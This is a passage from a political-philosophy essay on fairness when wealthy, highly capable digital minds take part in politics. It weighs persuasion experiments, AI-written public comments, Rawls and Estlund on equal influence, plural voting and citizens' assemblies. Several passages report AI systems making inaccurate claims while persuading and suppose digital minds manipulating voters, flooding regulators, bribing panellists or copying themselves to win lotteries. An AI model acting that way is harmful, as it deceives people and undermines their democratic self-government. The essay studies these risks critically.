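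Tailoring messages did little to make them more persuasive, even when the system knew a person's age, politics and stated reasons for their view. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found that tailored messages were not clearly better than a generic one. But both teams tested tailoring to strangers. An assistant that had read someone's messages for five years would know much more about them, and these experiments give little evidence of how persuasive it would be.

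The AI systems also made more errors when they gave more information. Overall, 81% of their claims were rated accurate in fact-checking. When the researchers told GPT-4o to rely on facts, the accurate share of its claims fell from 78% to 62%. They estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinion by 15.9 points, with about 30% of its claims inaccurate.

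The falsehoods themselves don't seem to persuade people. Telling one model to invent evidence made it less accurate but no more persuasive. But participants in the 2026 experiments were nearly as likely to trust a partner who made many false claims as one who made few. A persuader who doesn't care about the truth can therefore use more claims and lose almost no trust.

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models in experiments with 19,145 people. Instructing the models to use information made Claude and Grok more persuasive but GPT much less persuasive. AI conversations were also more persuasive than campaign advertisements. On college fees for illegal immigrants, for example, the conversations raised support by 20 percentage points and a video raised it by 13.5. That comparison favours the AI, because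 the video lasted a minute at most and the median conversation ran to seven turns.

Changing someone's opinion is also different from getting them to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), AI systems asked British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. In the larger of two experiments, the conversations raised signing by 19.7 percentage points. Arguing from facts about the issue was the least effective of eight strategies at getting signatures, although it was among the best at changing attitudes. The attitude changes came mostly from opponents of the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already agreed with it. A digital mind that wanted to stop a wealth cap might therefore gain more by getting the cap's existing opponents to act than by converting its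 supporters.

### Campaign texts and assistants in 2026

All these participants were paid for their time and attention, whereas campaigns in the 2026 American elections had to find people willing to talk without pay.

In April's Wisconsin Supreme Court race, a group supporting the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor, hired the company Convos to text voters. In under three weeks, Convos texted more than a million people and had just over 10,000 conversations, so about 1% engaged (Deseret News, 2026). Taylor won, but that doesn't show whether the texts helped. CBS News reports similar rates elsewhere. A Democratic candidate for Congress in West Virginia sent 23,000 texts and got about 400 conversations, and the consultancy Vector Political got 35,000 from more than 3 million.

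Vector trains its system in deep canvassing, a technique based on long, sympathetic listening. In the 2025 experiments, that strategy did worse than simply telling a model to be as persuasive as possible. Marty Santalucia, a partner at Vector with a financial interest in the service, says that between 10% and 20% of the people who reply stay for at least an hour.

Suppose a digital mind in the example polity texts all one million humans, and 1% of them talk to it. If one in 25 of those changes their vote, as in Lin's American experiment, it gains 400 votes, of which about 130 remain after a month. Even this estimate assumes that people who choose to talk to it respond as the experiment's paid participants did.

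The owner of an assistant already in use could reach many more people. Asharq Al-Awsat's *دراسة أميركية* reports a Pew survey from October 2026 in which 8% of American adults said they had used chatbots for information about that year's elections. In the example polity, 8% would be 80,000 people, and at the same rate of switching, 3,200 of them would change their votes.

Studies differ on how often chatbots give voting advice. According to a newspaper report, a Yale study followed about 2,500 people who used chatbots at least weekly. Once users had shared their political views, ChatGPT recommended a candidate in 79% of conversations and Claude in 40%. But when people in a Princeton study asked ChatGPT set questions through their own accounts, it named a better match in only 2 of 576 answers before the election and 34 of 616 afterwards (CITP Blog's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes)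 tell you who you should have* (2026)). The rates may differ because the Yale participants could talk back and forth with the chatbot, while the Princeton participants asked fixed questions. Neither study measured whether the advice changed anyone's vote.

AI systems might also persuade less if people suspect them of bias. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), researchers told some of the 2,144 American participants that ChatGPT was biased against their party before it argued with them about economics. It persuaded them about 28% less than it persuaded participants who had read no warning. An assistant would probably lose some influence if its owner openly used it for politics, so the owner would have a reason to hide that use.

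### Drafts, comments and procedure

Lobbyists often influence laws by drafting them. In 2013 the New York Times found that more than 70 lines of an 85-line banking bill in the US House of Representatives reflected Citigroup's recommendations. AI systems make such drafting easy. In October 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre, in Brazil, unanimously passed a law that stopped the city charging residents for stolen water meters. Councillor Ramiro Rosário then revealed that ChatGPT had written it from his 49-word prompt. The draft included ideas he hadn't requested, such as a 30-day deadline for replacing the meter.

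Rosário could have written a water-meter law without help, and Ellen could use the same tool to draft a plan for saving the hospital. Digital minds would have less of an advantage in drafting than in noticing what others miss. If a legislature considers 2,000 bills a year of 30 pages each, a person reading 40 pages an hour needs 1,500 hours to read them all, most of a working year. An AI system could read them in a day and flag each clause that affected its owner.

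Political procedures also have gaps that people can exploit. In 2023 Wisconsin's governor, Tony Evers, used his partial veto to delete the "20" and the hyphen from "2024-25" in a spending bill. This extended an annual increase in school funding until 2425, and the state's Supreme Court let it stand. Evers's staff found that gap with ordinary human ability. Software could search every statute and rulebook for similar gaps, but nobody seems to have published a test of how well AI systems do this.

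The best documented cases concern public comments, which American agencies must invite before they make most rules. Before the Federal Communications Commission repealed its net neutrality rules in 2017, it received more than 22 million comments. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. A campaign funded by broadband companies had filed 8.5 million of them supporting repeal, using real people's details, and one college student had used a simple program to file 7.7 million opposing it.

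Language models can word each public comment differently, so officials can't find the fakes by looking for repeated text. In 2019 Max Weiss, a Harvard student, used one to write 1,001 comments on a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid programme and submitted them to the federal website, where they made up more than half of the comments received. People who tried to tell his comments from real ones did no better than chance. He then told the agency what he had done.

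In 2025 Southern California's air quality regulator received more than 20,000 comments opposing a plan to discourage gas furnaces and water heaters. They came through a company that advertises AI tools for advocacy. The Los Angeles Times reported that when staff contacted a small sample of the supposed senders, at least three said they had sent nothing. The board rejected the plan 7 to 5, but industry groups had also lobbied hard, so it isn't clear how much the comments mattered.

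An agency may ignore a million identical comments on a proposed rule, but courts can overturn the rule if the agency fails to answer a significant objection. A digital mind could therefore have more effect by submitting 10,000 different technical objections than by submitting comments from 10,000 invented citizens. If each objection took two hours to answer, 20 officials would need about six months. They could use AI systems to help, but someone would still have to check that the answers would satisfy a court.

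Legislators also find it hard to tell who is writing to them. For *The potential impact of emerging technologies on democratic representation* (2023), Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent about 32,000 emails to some 7,000 American state legislators. Students wrote some of the emails and the language model GPT-3 wrote the rest. Legislators replied to the AI's emails less often, but by under 2 percentage points. A reply commits a legislator to very little, and the study didn't test whether the emails affected any votes.

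### When one side has far more skill

Each conversation in the persuasion experiments had only one persuader, while voters in a real campaign hear from several. If opposing effects cancelled out, an AI that moved opinion by 13 points and a champion debater who moved it back by 8 would leave a shift of 5. If both sides used equally persuasive AI systems on the same voter, neither would gain. Chatbots for Harris and Trump would have largely offset each other if each had reached the same number of voters who opposed its candidate.

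Humans would probably not have to argue against digital minds unaided, because they could use AI systems too, so the gap in skill might be modest. In the example polity, a digital mind has 10,000 times the wealth of a human. At 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in computing power, a model trained with 10,000 times as much computing power would move opinion by about 6 points more, which is a much smaller advantage in persuasion than in money.

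A digital mind's greater advantage would be the number of people it could talk to. If every human in the example polity agreed to one 14-minute political conversation a week, that would make 52 million conversations a year. At an invented price of 5 cents each, a digital mind could hold them all for $2.6 million. Human canvassers paid $20 an hour would cost about $243 million. However, voters have limited patience for politics, and digital minds would compete for it with one another as well as with humans.

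Existing spending limits might not cover a digital mind's conversations with voters. US law doesn't count a volunteer's unpaid time as a contribution, since few volunteers can knock on more than a hundred doors in a day. If digital minds were members of the political community, one could claim to be a volunteer while talking to thousands of voters at once. A legislature could count the cost of its computing as spending, or limit the hours that any member may give to a campaign.

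Lobbying might favour the abler side more than elections do. Opposing persuaders offset each other only if both take part, and obscure clauses in long bills often have no organised opponents. If human groups could follow 50 of the legislature's 2,000 bills closely and digital minds could follow all of them, the digital minds would face no informed opposition on the other 1,950. Human groups could use AI systems to monitor the rest, but they would then depend on the companies that supplied those systems.

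That dependence could matter even if everyone had equal access. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that suppliers can decide which positions their models will argue for. If the 100 digital minds ran the assistants that everyone else used, a human who asked for the best case for a wealth cap might get a weak one without knowing it.

None of these experiments tested a system far more capable than the best humans in every respect. The AI that beat the debaters did so by typing faster, and it did no better than they did when it typed at their speed. A more intelligent system might find better arguments, or human opinion might be hard to move beyond a certain point. The experiments also measured the effect of only one or a few conversations. Most of that effect had faded ten months later, but a person who talked to the same assistant every evening would not have a ten-month gap between conversations.

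## Whether influence gained through greater ability is unfair

Rawls's test compares only citizens who are "similarly gifted and motivated", so it lets Ruth have more influence than Ellen if Ruth argues better. The article *Political Equality, Epistocracy, and Expensive Tastes* similarly describes the purest form of democracy as a regime in which citizens with the same aptitude and motivation have equal influence, whatever their wealth.

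Suppose one digital mind in the example polity gives away all but $100,000 of its $1 billion, leaving it exactly as rich as a human. It is still a far better economist, lawyer and speaker than any human, and within a few years the legislature is passing most of what it proposes. Read literally, Rawls's test permits this. No human has similar gifts, so the test compares this mind only with other digital minds, and it requires only that the rich ones have no better chance of influence than the poor ones. A polity could therefore pass the test even if its humans had almost no influence.

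### Letting the best arguments win

One could accept this result. David Estlund, in *Political Quality* (2000), says he knows of no democratic theorist who regrets the extra influence people gain by offering good reasons to listeners who appreciate them. If equal respect allows that kind of unequal influence, he argues, then unequal influence doesn't in itself violate equal respect. A digital mind that persuaded everyone by sound argument would wrong nobody, and its listeners would probably understand the question better.

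But an advocate can be persuasive without giving good reasons. Persuasion is rational when a listener changes her mind because she has weighed the reasons and found them good. Manipulation changes her mind by getting around her judgement, for example by frightening her or exploiting a recent bereavement. Much skilled advocacy falls between the two. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, chatbots moved some voters towards Harris and others towards Trump, so their success couldn't show which candidate had the better case. An able advocate can also mislead with true statements alone, by leaving others out. And a listener who hears 37 factual claims in a 14-minute conversation can't check them, so she is mostly trusting the speaker. Estlund's defence therefore covers a digital mind's influence only as far as its listeners can judge what it tells them, which gets harder as the gap in ability widens.

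Rawls also made his allowance for talent while assuming that people are "roughly similar in physical and mental powers", so that nobody can dominate the rest. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar quote this assumption and doubt that it would hold for artificial persons.

Among humans, every class has talented people, so warehouse workers can still have able spokespeople when talent brings political influence. In the example polity, the ablest members might all be digital minds, who would disagree with everyone else about how much wealth to share. Letting ability bring influence would then give one side of the main political dispute most of the influence.

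### Ability that money buys

The test depends on our being able to tell talent from wealth, which may be impossible for digital minds. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar note that developers can make language models more capable without changing their basic design, by using more computing power to train and run them.

The computing power used to run a mind is the easier case. Suppose a digital mind with $1 billion copies itself and gives the copy $1,000. The two are equally gifted, but the original can afford to think about the wealth cap for far longer before it writes anything. Rawls's test rules out that advantage, as long as "gifted" refers to the mind itself and not to how well it performs with the hardware it can afford.

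Speed is similar. A mind that thinks a thousand times faster than a person can do about 19 years of thinking in a week. Among humans, wealth buys time for politics, which is why Ruth could take four months off to run for the council and Ellen couldn't. If Ruth's free time counts as an advantage of wealth, so should the hardware that lets a digital mind think so fast. Much of what looks like superior talent might be extra time. For example, the AI systems that beat champion debaters did so mainly by writing faster.

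Training is harder to classify, because it happens before the mind exists and someone else pays for it. A company that spends $10 billion on training will probably produce a more capable mind than one that spends $10 million, and both minds may own nothing. Rawls wanted people with the same endowments to have the same chances whatever class they come from. For a digital mind, the nearest equivalent to class of origin is its maker's budget, but that budget also largely determines its endowments. We therefore can't hold endowments fixed while varying the budget, as Rawls's test requires.

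The test's other condition, motivation, has the same problem. A developer could train a mind to care only about defeating the wealth cap. Under the test, the mind's extra influence would then be acceptable because it resulted from strong motivation, even though the developer had paid for that motivation.

Human talent also depends on money, so this argument may seem to count against human talent too. Ruth's eloquence may owe something to her school, and she did no more to deserve her genes than a digital mind did to deserve its training. The difference is only one of degree, but it is very large. No school could have made Ruth think a thousand times faster, while a digital mind's owner might achieve that by buying hardware. If we count bought ability as a use of wealth, the guarantee of fair value applies to it directly. A state can also reduce the gap by buying Ellen computing power, even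 though it can't give her a better memory.

### Replacing the test

Some philosophers' standards of political equality don't mention ability. Harry Brighouse, whom Estlund quotes, calls for "equal availability of political influence". *Political Equality of What?* (Wodak 2023) describes equal opportunity for influence as the dominant view among political egalitarians. On this view, people who had the opportunity for influence but chose not to use it have no complaint. Taken literally, the digital mind that gave away its fortune would still violate equal availability, since influence is far more available to it than to Ellen.

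But the requirement Brighouse states is that politics be insulated from inequalities of income and wealth, and Estlund gives a reason not to extend it to ability. A coin toss, or a vote that nobody had discussed beforehand, would give everyone perfectly equal influence, but it would do so by stopping people from learning from one another.

*Having Enough of a Say* argues that everyone should have enough say, but not necessarily an equal say. It objects to requiring equality because giving nobody a vote would be just as equal as giving everyone one vote. Under a sufficiency standard, a digital mind could have more influence than a human as long as every human had enough. This standard would rule out a polity in which humans have almost no influence, but someone would still have to decide how much is enough.

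Kolodny is concerned with whether anyone stands beneath anyone else. Similarly, Cox (2022), in *Democracy and Social Equality*, finds that equal opportunity to influence political decisions appears necessary for members of a society to relate as equals. An abler mind doesn't become Ellen's superior just by making a good case that she can reject, but it does if officials stop checking its advice or she can no longer tell when she ought to disagree with it, because its will then determines the laws she lives under. Kolodny's followers therefore have a reason to care about the difference between persuasion and manipulation, even when the manipulator's policies are good.

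Lechterman, in *The Perfect Politician*, suspects that this kind of argument fails against a sufficiently capable AI ruler. He imagines an "algocrat" that governs by its own judgements about justice but may not create a social hierarchy, because it doesn't live among people or claim privileges. Yet the algocrat enforces its judgements on people who may disagree, which seems enough to make it a superior. The argument from social equality applies more clearly to a digital mind that is a member of the polity, since it lives among humans, owns property and competes with them for resources. Lechterman also suggests that people may want laws that come from their own agency, though he allows that many might give this up in return for much less injustice.

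Dworkin's work supports the opposite conclusion. As Josse explains in *Dworkin and Political Equality*, Dworkin distinguished political impact from political influence. Your impact is the difference you make by your own vote, while your influence also includes the difference you make by leading other people to vote as you do. If a digital mind changed the votes of 400 humans by texting everyone in the example polity, its impact would be one vote, the same as Ellen's, but its influence would be 401 votes. Dworkin thought democracy requires roughly equal impact among voters but not equal influence.

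In his 1989 lecture *Equality, Democracy, and Constitution*, Dworkin compares the people in a democracy to an orchestra, whose members each intend to contribute to a joint performance. In the version of this idea he favours, the people act together but each judges for themselves. A citizen who convinces others has therefore taken nothing from them, because they still judged for themselves. This reasoning would give a digital mind one vote and leave it free to argue honestly as much as it liked, but it wouldn't protect a mind that got its way by bypassing other people's judgement.

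### Extra votes for better judges

John Stuart Mill went further in 1861 and proposed that some people should have unequal impact. Everyone would have a vote, and people who were likely to vote more wisely, such as the better educated, would have two or more. Rawls thought that this could be just in principle. Estlund, in *One Person, at Least One Vote?*, argues that this was no slip, because it follows from the structure of Rawls's theory:

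1. The political liberties matter mainly because they protect other basic liberties, such as freedom of conscience.
2. Some voters may be better than others at choosing laws that protect those liberties.
3. If giving those voters extra votes made everyone's other liberties more secure, people with fewer votes would gain too.
4. Those people would therefore have reason to accept the inequality, just as they accept inequalities of income that leave the poorest better off.

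On Estlund's reading of Rawls, the guarantee of fair value doesn't block this argument. It stops wealth from distorting whatever distribution of votes the constitution sets, but doesn't require the votes to be equal. (Mill ruled out extra votes for property, except as a temporary expedient.) Estlund doesn't advocate plural voting here, but he points out that anyone who treats the equal vote as inviolable must be willing to keep it even if that makes everyone's freedom of speech and conscience less safe.

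Digital minds could make the second premise much more plausible. Rawls compared the state to a ship whose passengers let the captain steer because the captain knows more than they do and wants to arrive safely as much as they do. A digital mind might know more than any human but not share the passengers' interests. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar note that an artificial person could restore itself from a perfectly preserved copy, so it might resemble a captain who can survive the shipwreck. The 100 digital minds and the million humans may want opposite things on the wealth cap.

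The numbers are also awkward. The table assumes that all the digital minds vote the same way.

| Votes for each digital mind | Share of all votes | Largest human majority they could overturn |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.01% | 50.005% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 50.05% |
| 1,000 | 9% | 55% |
| 5,000 | 33% | 75% |
| 10,001 | Just over 50% | Any |

If the digital minds had ten votes each, they could almost never save the humans from a mistake, but with a few thousand each they could often overrule a clear majority. Mill insisted that the favoured voters must never be able to outvote everyone else, which here would limit each digital mind to fewer than 10,000 votes. Even within that limit, a group with a third of the votes would usually get its way.

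One objection to Mill's plural voting is that having fewer votes than others is humiliating. Estlund answers that a blow to self-respect counts against an arrangement only if it is a reasonable reaction, and that plural voting doesn't imply that anyone's interests matter less. He adds that people's self-respect may also suffer if a worse voting system needlessly endangers their liberties. His answer is fair when anyone can earn a second vote by studying, but it is less convincing when no human could ever qualify, because the law would then permanently rank one kind of member above another.

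Li (2022) argues that people who believe in distributive equality should also reject plural voting, because they can't consistently apply the moral equality behind that belief to distribution alone. Estlund would reply that moral equality directly forbids only inequalities that treat some people as mattering less.

A better reply is that people can't agree on who the better judges are. In his 2000 essay, Estlund held that no test of political wisdom would be acceptable from every reasonable point of view, so nobody's superior wisdom can justify giving them more power. Education is the usual test proposed, but it is correlated with race and class, so it could reward those instead of good judgement. If a legislature tested digital minds on their predictions, such as what a new tax would do to rents, it would not be testing whether they can judge if the tax is fair, and a developer could train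 a mind to pass any exam the legislature published.

Estlund suggests that Mill's reasoning could support extra votes for groups whose liberties are persistently at risk. These groups might include humans who had become politically weak compared with digital minds, and digital minds that other people owned.

### Public AI advisers

A state could give every human free use of a capable AI system that explains bills, checks claims and helps draft replies. If a digital mind told Ellen 37 things about the hospital in 14 minutes, she could ask the system which of them were false and what the digital mind had left out. Spending $100 a year on each human would take 1% of the example polity's revenue. That would cover 2,000 conversations per person if each cost 5 cents.

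In *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, Lazar and Manuali (2024) say language models should be kept well away from formal decisions but think they can strengthen the informal debate in which people seek information and hold leaders to account. An adviser fits that role as long as it doesn't act for its user. Lechterman describes a proposal by the physicist César Hidalgo to give all citizens their own bots, which would negotiate with one another and approve legislation. Lazar and Manuali describe a project in which 84% of participants said the statement assigned to them captured their view on abortion policy excellently or exceptionally. If bots voted for the humans in the example polity with the same success rate, 160,000 humans would have a bot that captured their views less well.

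Advisers restrict nobody's speech, so a digital mind that is a member has no complaint about them. They also protect people against manipulation without requiring a court to define it. But an adviser much less able than the digital mind might miss the most important omission, and a government that ran the advisers could bias them in its own favour. It would be safer for the state to pay for several independent advisers and let people choose among them. Many people wouldn't use one, just as most Seattle residents don't use their vouchers.

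Estlund suggests a way to pay for such help. People who buy political input, such as advertising, could pay a surcharge that subsidises input for everyone else. If a digital mind spent $2.6 million on 52 million conversations with voters, a 100% surcharge would pay for 52 conversations with an adviser for every human. The digital mind would still have far more influence than a human, but everyone would have more chance to think and respond.

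### Disclosing what a speaker is

Requiring digital minds to disclose what they are before they discuss politics probably wouldn't reduce their influence much. The participants in Lin and colleagues' American experiment knew they were talking to an AI, and many still shifted their views. Warning people that ChatGPT was biased against their party did make it less persuasive, which suggests that listeners care more about a speaker's motives than about whether it is human.

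For a member, such a law would resemble a duty to announce one's religion before speaking at a public meeting. People also have reasons to speak anonymously. In 1995 the US Supreme Court protected a woman in Ohio who had handed out unsigned leaflets against a school tax. A fairer rule would make any speaker reveal who is paying and how many people are having the same conversation with it. This rule would tell voters a lot about a digital mind talking to 40,000 of them at once, and it would hardly affect Ellen. If the speaker is only a tool, a duty to disclose that it is an AI is much easier to justify, because a tool has no standing of its own to protect.

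### Limits on political computing

A legislature could set the same limit for everyone on the computing power they use for political speech. This would target the part of ability that money buys most directly, but it might also restrict thought. A digital mind does all its thinking on computers, so a limit on the computing it devotes to politics would also limit how long it may consider what justice requires, a restriction no free society places on humans.

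A polity could instead limit how widely each member may spread a message. Suppose each member could hold at most 1,000 private conversations about an election each year, including any that an AI system held for them. Few humans would reach that limit, which is almost three conversations a day. The 100 digital minds together could then hold 100,000 conversations a year, whereas without the limit a single one could hold 52 million. The rule would apply equally to all members, whatever they say, so it would probably meet Rawls's conditions on content and on fairness between groups.

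Estlund warns against equality that leaves everyone with very little. A listener learns more from a debate in which one side speaks for 60 minutes and the other for 50 than from one in which each has two minutes. A limit of ten conversations a year would cut debate too far. With a limit of 1,000 the danger is smaller, because human attention is limited anyway, and someone who spends an evening talking to a digital mind about the wealth cap has less time to discuss it with a neighbour.

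A limit of this kind wouldn't stop a digital mind from writing one brilliant article that persuaded everybody. On Dworkin's view, nobody should want to stop that. The same is true on Estlund's view if the article offered good reasons.

### Forums for humans only

Some discussions could exclude AI participants. People might find it easier to work out what they think in a meeting where nobody can produce 300 words in a second. Private associations, such as churches and unions, already choose who may attend their meetings, and a digital mind excluded from one association's meetings would still be free to speak elsewhere.

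Closing an official hearing to digital minds is much harder to defend if they are members. It would take away their equal legal right to speak, a formal political liberty, rather than only reduce what that right is worth. A poor digital mind that wanted to testify about a law on switching off minds like itself would suffer most. Giving each speaker the same time limit would achieve much of the same purpose, because typing speed doesn't help a speaker who has three minutes at a microphone.

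It would also be hard to keep the influence of digital minds out of closed forums. A human could read out a speech at a town meeting that a digital mind had written. Ushers could collect phones at the door, but people could still bring in notes, and an online forum couldn't even collect phones.

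## Citizens' assemblies chosen by lot

A polity could fill some seats by lottery instead of election. If a lottery chose the people who decide about the hospital, Ruth's money wouldn't help her get a seat, and Ellen would have the same chance as Ruth. Political theorists call this method sortition. Ancient Athens filled most of its public offices this way. Today governments mostly use it for citizens' assemblies, in which a group of ordinary people studies a question, often over several weekends, and recommends what to do.

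### From invitation to recommendation

Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues (2021), in *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens’ assemblies*, describe how organisers usually choose the members:

1. They invite thousands of people at random, of whom 2% to 5% typically agree.
2. The volunteers report their sex, age, education and any other features that matter to the topic.
3. The organisers set quotas that roughly match the population. A panel of 40 might need between 19 and 21 women, for example.
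4. A computer program uses chance to choose a panel that meets every quota.

The members then hear from experts and interested groups, discuss the question and vote on recommendations to the body that set up the assembly.

Organisers need quotas because some kinds of people volunteer more than others. Suppose 300 people volunteer for 60 seats, and 200 of them are graduates, although graduates make up only a third of the population. A quota that matches the population gives graduates 20 seats and everyone else 40, so each graduate volunteer has a 10% chance of a seat and each other volunteer has a 40% chance.

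Older selection programs found a panel that met the quotas without limiting how unequal volunteers' chances of selection became. In one assembly, 1,727 people volunteered for 110 seats, an average chance of 6.4%, but a widely used program gave at least one volunteer a chance of 0.03% or less. Flanigan and colleagues' program, LEXIMIN, raises the lowest chance as far as the quotas allow, then the second lowest, and so on. It would have given every volunteer for that assembly a chance of at least 2.6%.

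LEXIMIN draws from only a few of the possible panels, so some volunteers may nearly always be chosen together. In *Maximally Random Sortition* (2026), de Azevedo and Gölz instead make every valid panel equally likely, as if the organisers kept drawing random groups until one met all the quotas. Their program did this for 78 of 86 real selection problems. They add that an unpredictable panel is harder to bribe.

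### What money can still reach

An assembly chosen by lot has no candidates, so nobody can pay for a campaign. Donors also can't befriend members over many years, because members serve briefly and nobody knows in advance who they will be. But money can still affect which questions the assembly gets, which experts it hears, what outsiders tell its members, and what the government does with its recommendations. Three well-known cases show how much depends on the choice of questions and the government's response.

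| | Members | Who chose the topics | What happened next |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ireland's Convention on the Constitution, 2012–14 | 66 citizens chosen by lot, 33 politicians and a chair | Parliament chose eight and the members two | By the end of 2018, three of the ten topics had gone to referendums, and two changes passed |
| French climate convention, 2019–20 | 150 citizens chosen by lot | The government | Disputed, but the government weakened many of the 149 proposals |
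| Ostbelgien, Belgium's German-speaking region, since 2019 | Assemblies of up to 50 residents | A permanent council of 24 former assembly members, chosen by lot | Parliament must debate each set of recommendations and give reasons for rejecting any |

The Irish convention recommended same-sex marriage, which voters approved in 2015. A later assembly of 99 citizens and a chair recommended liberal abortion laws, and in 2018 two thirds of voters voted to lift the constitutional ban. Campaigners on both sides had tried to influence that assembly through its public consultation, which drew about 13,000 submissions. In 2018 the organisers also dropped seven replacement members after learning that a recruiter had found them through acquaintances instead of at random.

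In France, President Macron had promised to pass on the convention's proposals "without filter". He rejected three and said he accepted the other 146. The news site Reporterre found that the government had adopted only about 10% unchanged by March 2021. These figures differ so much because a government can accept a proposal and then weaken it. Members wanted to end domestic flights on routes that a train could cover in under four hours, but the law set the limit at two and a half. They wanted a weight tax on cars above 1,400 kg, but it began at 1,800 kg. Airlines and carmakers had lobbied against the proposals. In their last session, the members rated the government's response 3.3 out of 10 on average.

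According to an essay on AI and democracy from the Knight First Amendment Institute, Macron's use of assemblies to address public discontent appears to have failed. The Irish assemblies probably did better partly because their main proposals went to the voters, who could approve them regardless of what lobbyists told ministers. But politicians decided which proposals would get a referendum.

If the example polity's assembly recommended a $10 million wealth cap, the digital minds could wait until it disbanded and then lobby the legislature for a $500 million cap, without having to influence any assembly members. The Ostbelgien model makes this more awkward because politicians have to explain their decisions publicly, but a well-paid lobbyist can give them a respectable reason.

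### Should people chosen by lot make the laws?

The philosopher Alexander Guerrero would remove that last step. Guerrero (2021), in *The Promise and Peril of Single-Issue Legislatures*, imagines replacing the US Congress with thirty legislatures, each dealing with one subject such as health or trade. Each would have 300 members chosen by lot for three-year terms, with 100 replaced every year. (His 2024 book has 20 legislatures, according to Greene (2026), in *Lottocracy*.) Members would earn perhaps $500,000 a year, provided they had no prohibited contact with interested parties and took nothing from them before or after serving.

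He argues that most voters can't follow what their representatives do or judge whether it is good for them. Elections therefore give politicians little reason to serve voters, while donors, who do pay attention, give them plenty of reason to serve the rich. Members chosen by lot need no donors. They would also spend months learning about one subject, so their conclusions should resemble what other citizens would think if they had the same time to study it.

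Scott's *Ensuring Fair Value* applies the idea of choosing legislators by lot to Rawls's test for the fair value of political liberties. Elections favour people with money, connections and friends in the media, and spending rules can't remove all of those advantages without restricting free speech. A lottery gives every citizen the same chance of office. That more than satisfies the part of the test about holding office, because the chance doesn't depend even on talent. The part about influence is harder to meet, since people outside the legislature would still differ greatly in how well they could get their views across to members.

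A lottery would close the legal ways of buying influence over who holds office, but it would also give rich digital minds more reason to try illegal ones, such as bribery. One digital mind could offer $5 million, ten times a member's annual salary, to each of 151 members of a 300-member legislature, for a total of $755 million.

The choice of experts might be easier to exploit. Guerrero suggests drawing them at random from people with recognised qualifications, such as advanced degrees and published research, so that a briber would have to corrupt a whole academic field. A lineage of 10,000 copies could earn the qualifications honestly and fill most of the list. *Lottocracy*, a review of his book in Boston Review, also describes a system in which advocates would earn the right to speak partly by collecting signatures. AI systems are already good at persuading people to sign petitions.

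The political theorist Hélène Landemore defends a looser arrangement in *Open Democracy* (2020). Its central body is a large assembly chosen by lot, which sets the agenda and makes laws. Other citizens can send in ideas online, force a question onto the agenda with enough signatures, and decide some matters by referendum.

Critics object to lawmaking by lot for different reasons:

- **No accountability.** Landa and Pevnick (2020), in *Is Random Selection a Cure for the Ills of Electoral Representation?*, doubt that lotteries would cure the faults of elections. Voters can at least remove a politician who serves the rich, but they can't remove a member who never stood for election.
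- **Blind deference.** Cristina Lafont argues that everyone outside the assembly would have to obey people they had not chosen and couldn't correct. That some members resemble me is no guarantee that they reach the conclusions I would.
- **Lost equality.** Lachlan Umbers defends universal suffrage and majority rule in *Against Lottocracy*, whose abstract Equality by Lot (2019) reprinted. He argues that lawmaking by lot conflicts with social equality, since a few people would hold power that everyone else lacked.

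The third objection is strong in a large country. Guerrero's thirty legislatures would need 3,000 new members a year, so an American adult's chance of ever serving over fifty years would be less than one in 1,500. Scott quotes Lafont and the political theorist Nadia Urbinati as saying that a lottery is a fair way to distribute a good only when not everyone with a claim to it can have it. Scott replies that political office is such a good. That is true, but everyone can have a vote, and under Guerrero's plan people would no longer use their votes to choose legislators.

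To answer the critics, Scott would add votes to approve or recall members, and referendums on which topics to tackle first. All of these would bring back the campaigns that the lottery abolished. If a member spoke up for a wealth cap, a digital mind could spend $10 million on a campaign to recall her, which would make other members wary of doing the same. Landemore's referendums have the same weakness. The more power a polity gives the public to correct an assembly, the more it needs the spending limits and vouchers that elections need.

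The essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute instead criticizes assemblies for leaving out power. Parties, unions and churches last for decades, and their members learn to bargain with opponents they will meet again. Its example is the debate over an American algorithm for allocating donated kidneys, which took patients, doctors and donors' families ten years to settle. This objection matters more when one side consists of digital minds, who may live indefinitely. A panel breaks up after a few months, but the digital minds would still be there to argue with the next one.

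Panels chosen by lot may do better at narrower tasks, such as setting limits on campaign spending. Their members would not be seeking re-election, so they would have less of a conflict of interest than politicians do.

### Drawing a panel in the example polity

Suppose the example polity draws a panel of 100 from all its members, including the digital minds. Before copying, the digital minds are 100 of the 1,000,100 members, so a panel has about a 1% chance of including any of them. If the polity formed one panel a year, a panel would include a digital mind about once a century.

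If each digital mind then makes 9,999 copies of itself, half of all members are digital. The panel now has about a 46% chance of a digital majority, a 46% chance of a human majority and an 8% chance of an even split. Enlarging the panel to 300 seats raises the chance of a digital majority to almost 48%, so about 14 of Guerrero's thirty legislatures would have one, and chance would determine whether the legislature in charge of taxes was among them.

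These figures assume that everyone the lottery picks agrees to serve. If 3% of humans and every digital mind accept, 10,000 invitations sent after copying would bring in about 150 human volunteers and 5,000 digital ones. A simple draw from these volunteers would give digital minds about 97 of the 100 seats. Before copying, their higher acceptance rate would raise the chance of at least one digital member from 1% to about 28%.

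The polity could change the rules in several ways.

| Rule for a panel of 100 | Before copying | After copying |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simple lottery, everyone serves | 1% chance of any digital member | 46% chance of a digital majority |
| Quota that matches each group's share of members | No digital members | 50 digital members |
| One ticket for each lineage | 1% chance of any digital member | 1% chance of any digital member |
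| Ten seats reserved for digital minds | 10 digital members | 10 digital members |
| Separate human and digital chambers, which must both agree | Each group can block the other | Each group can block the other |

A matching quota prevents a digital majority, but after copying it also prevents a human majority. If every vote on the wealth cap split 50–50 and a tie left the law unchanged, the cap would never pass, whereas it would have a 46% chance under the simple lottery. The quota therefore protects humans who fear new laws that favour digital minds, but it works against humans who want to change how wealth is distributed. Separate chambers have the same effect and also make alliances harder to form. In a mixed panel, one digital mind that favoured the cap could turn a 50–50 split into 51–49, but in separate chambers at least 50 other digital minds would have to agree with it.

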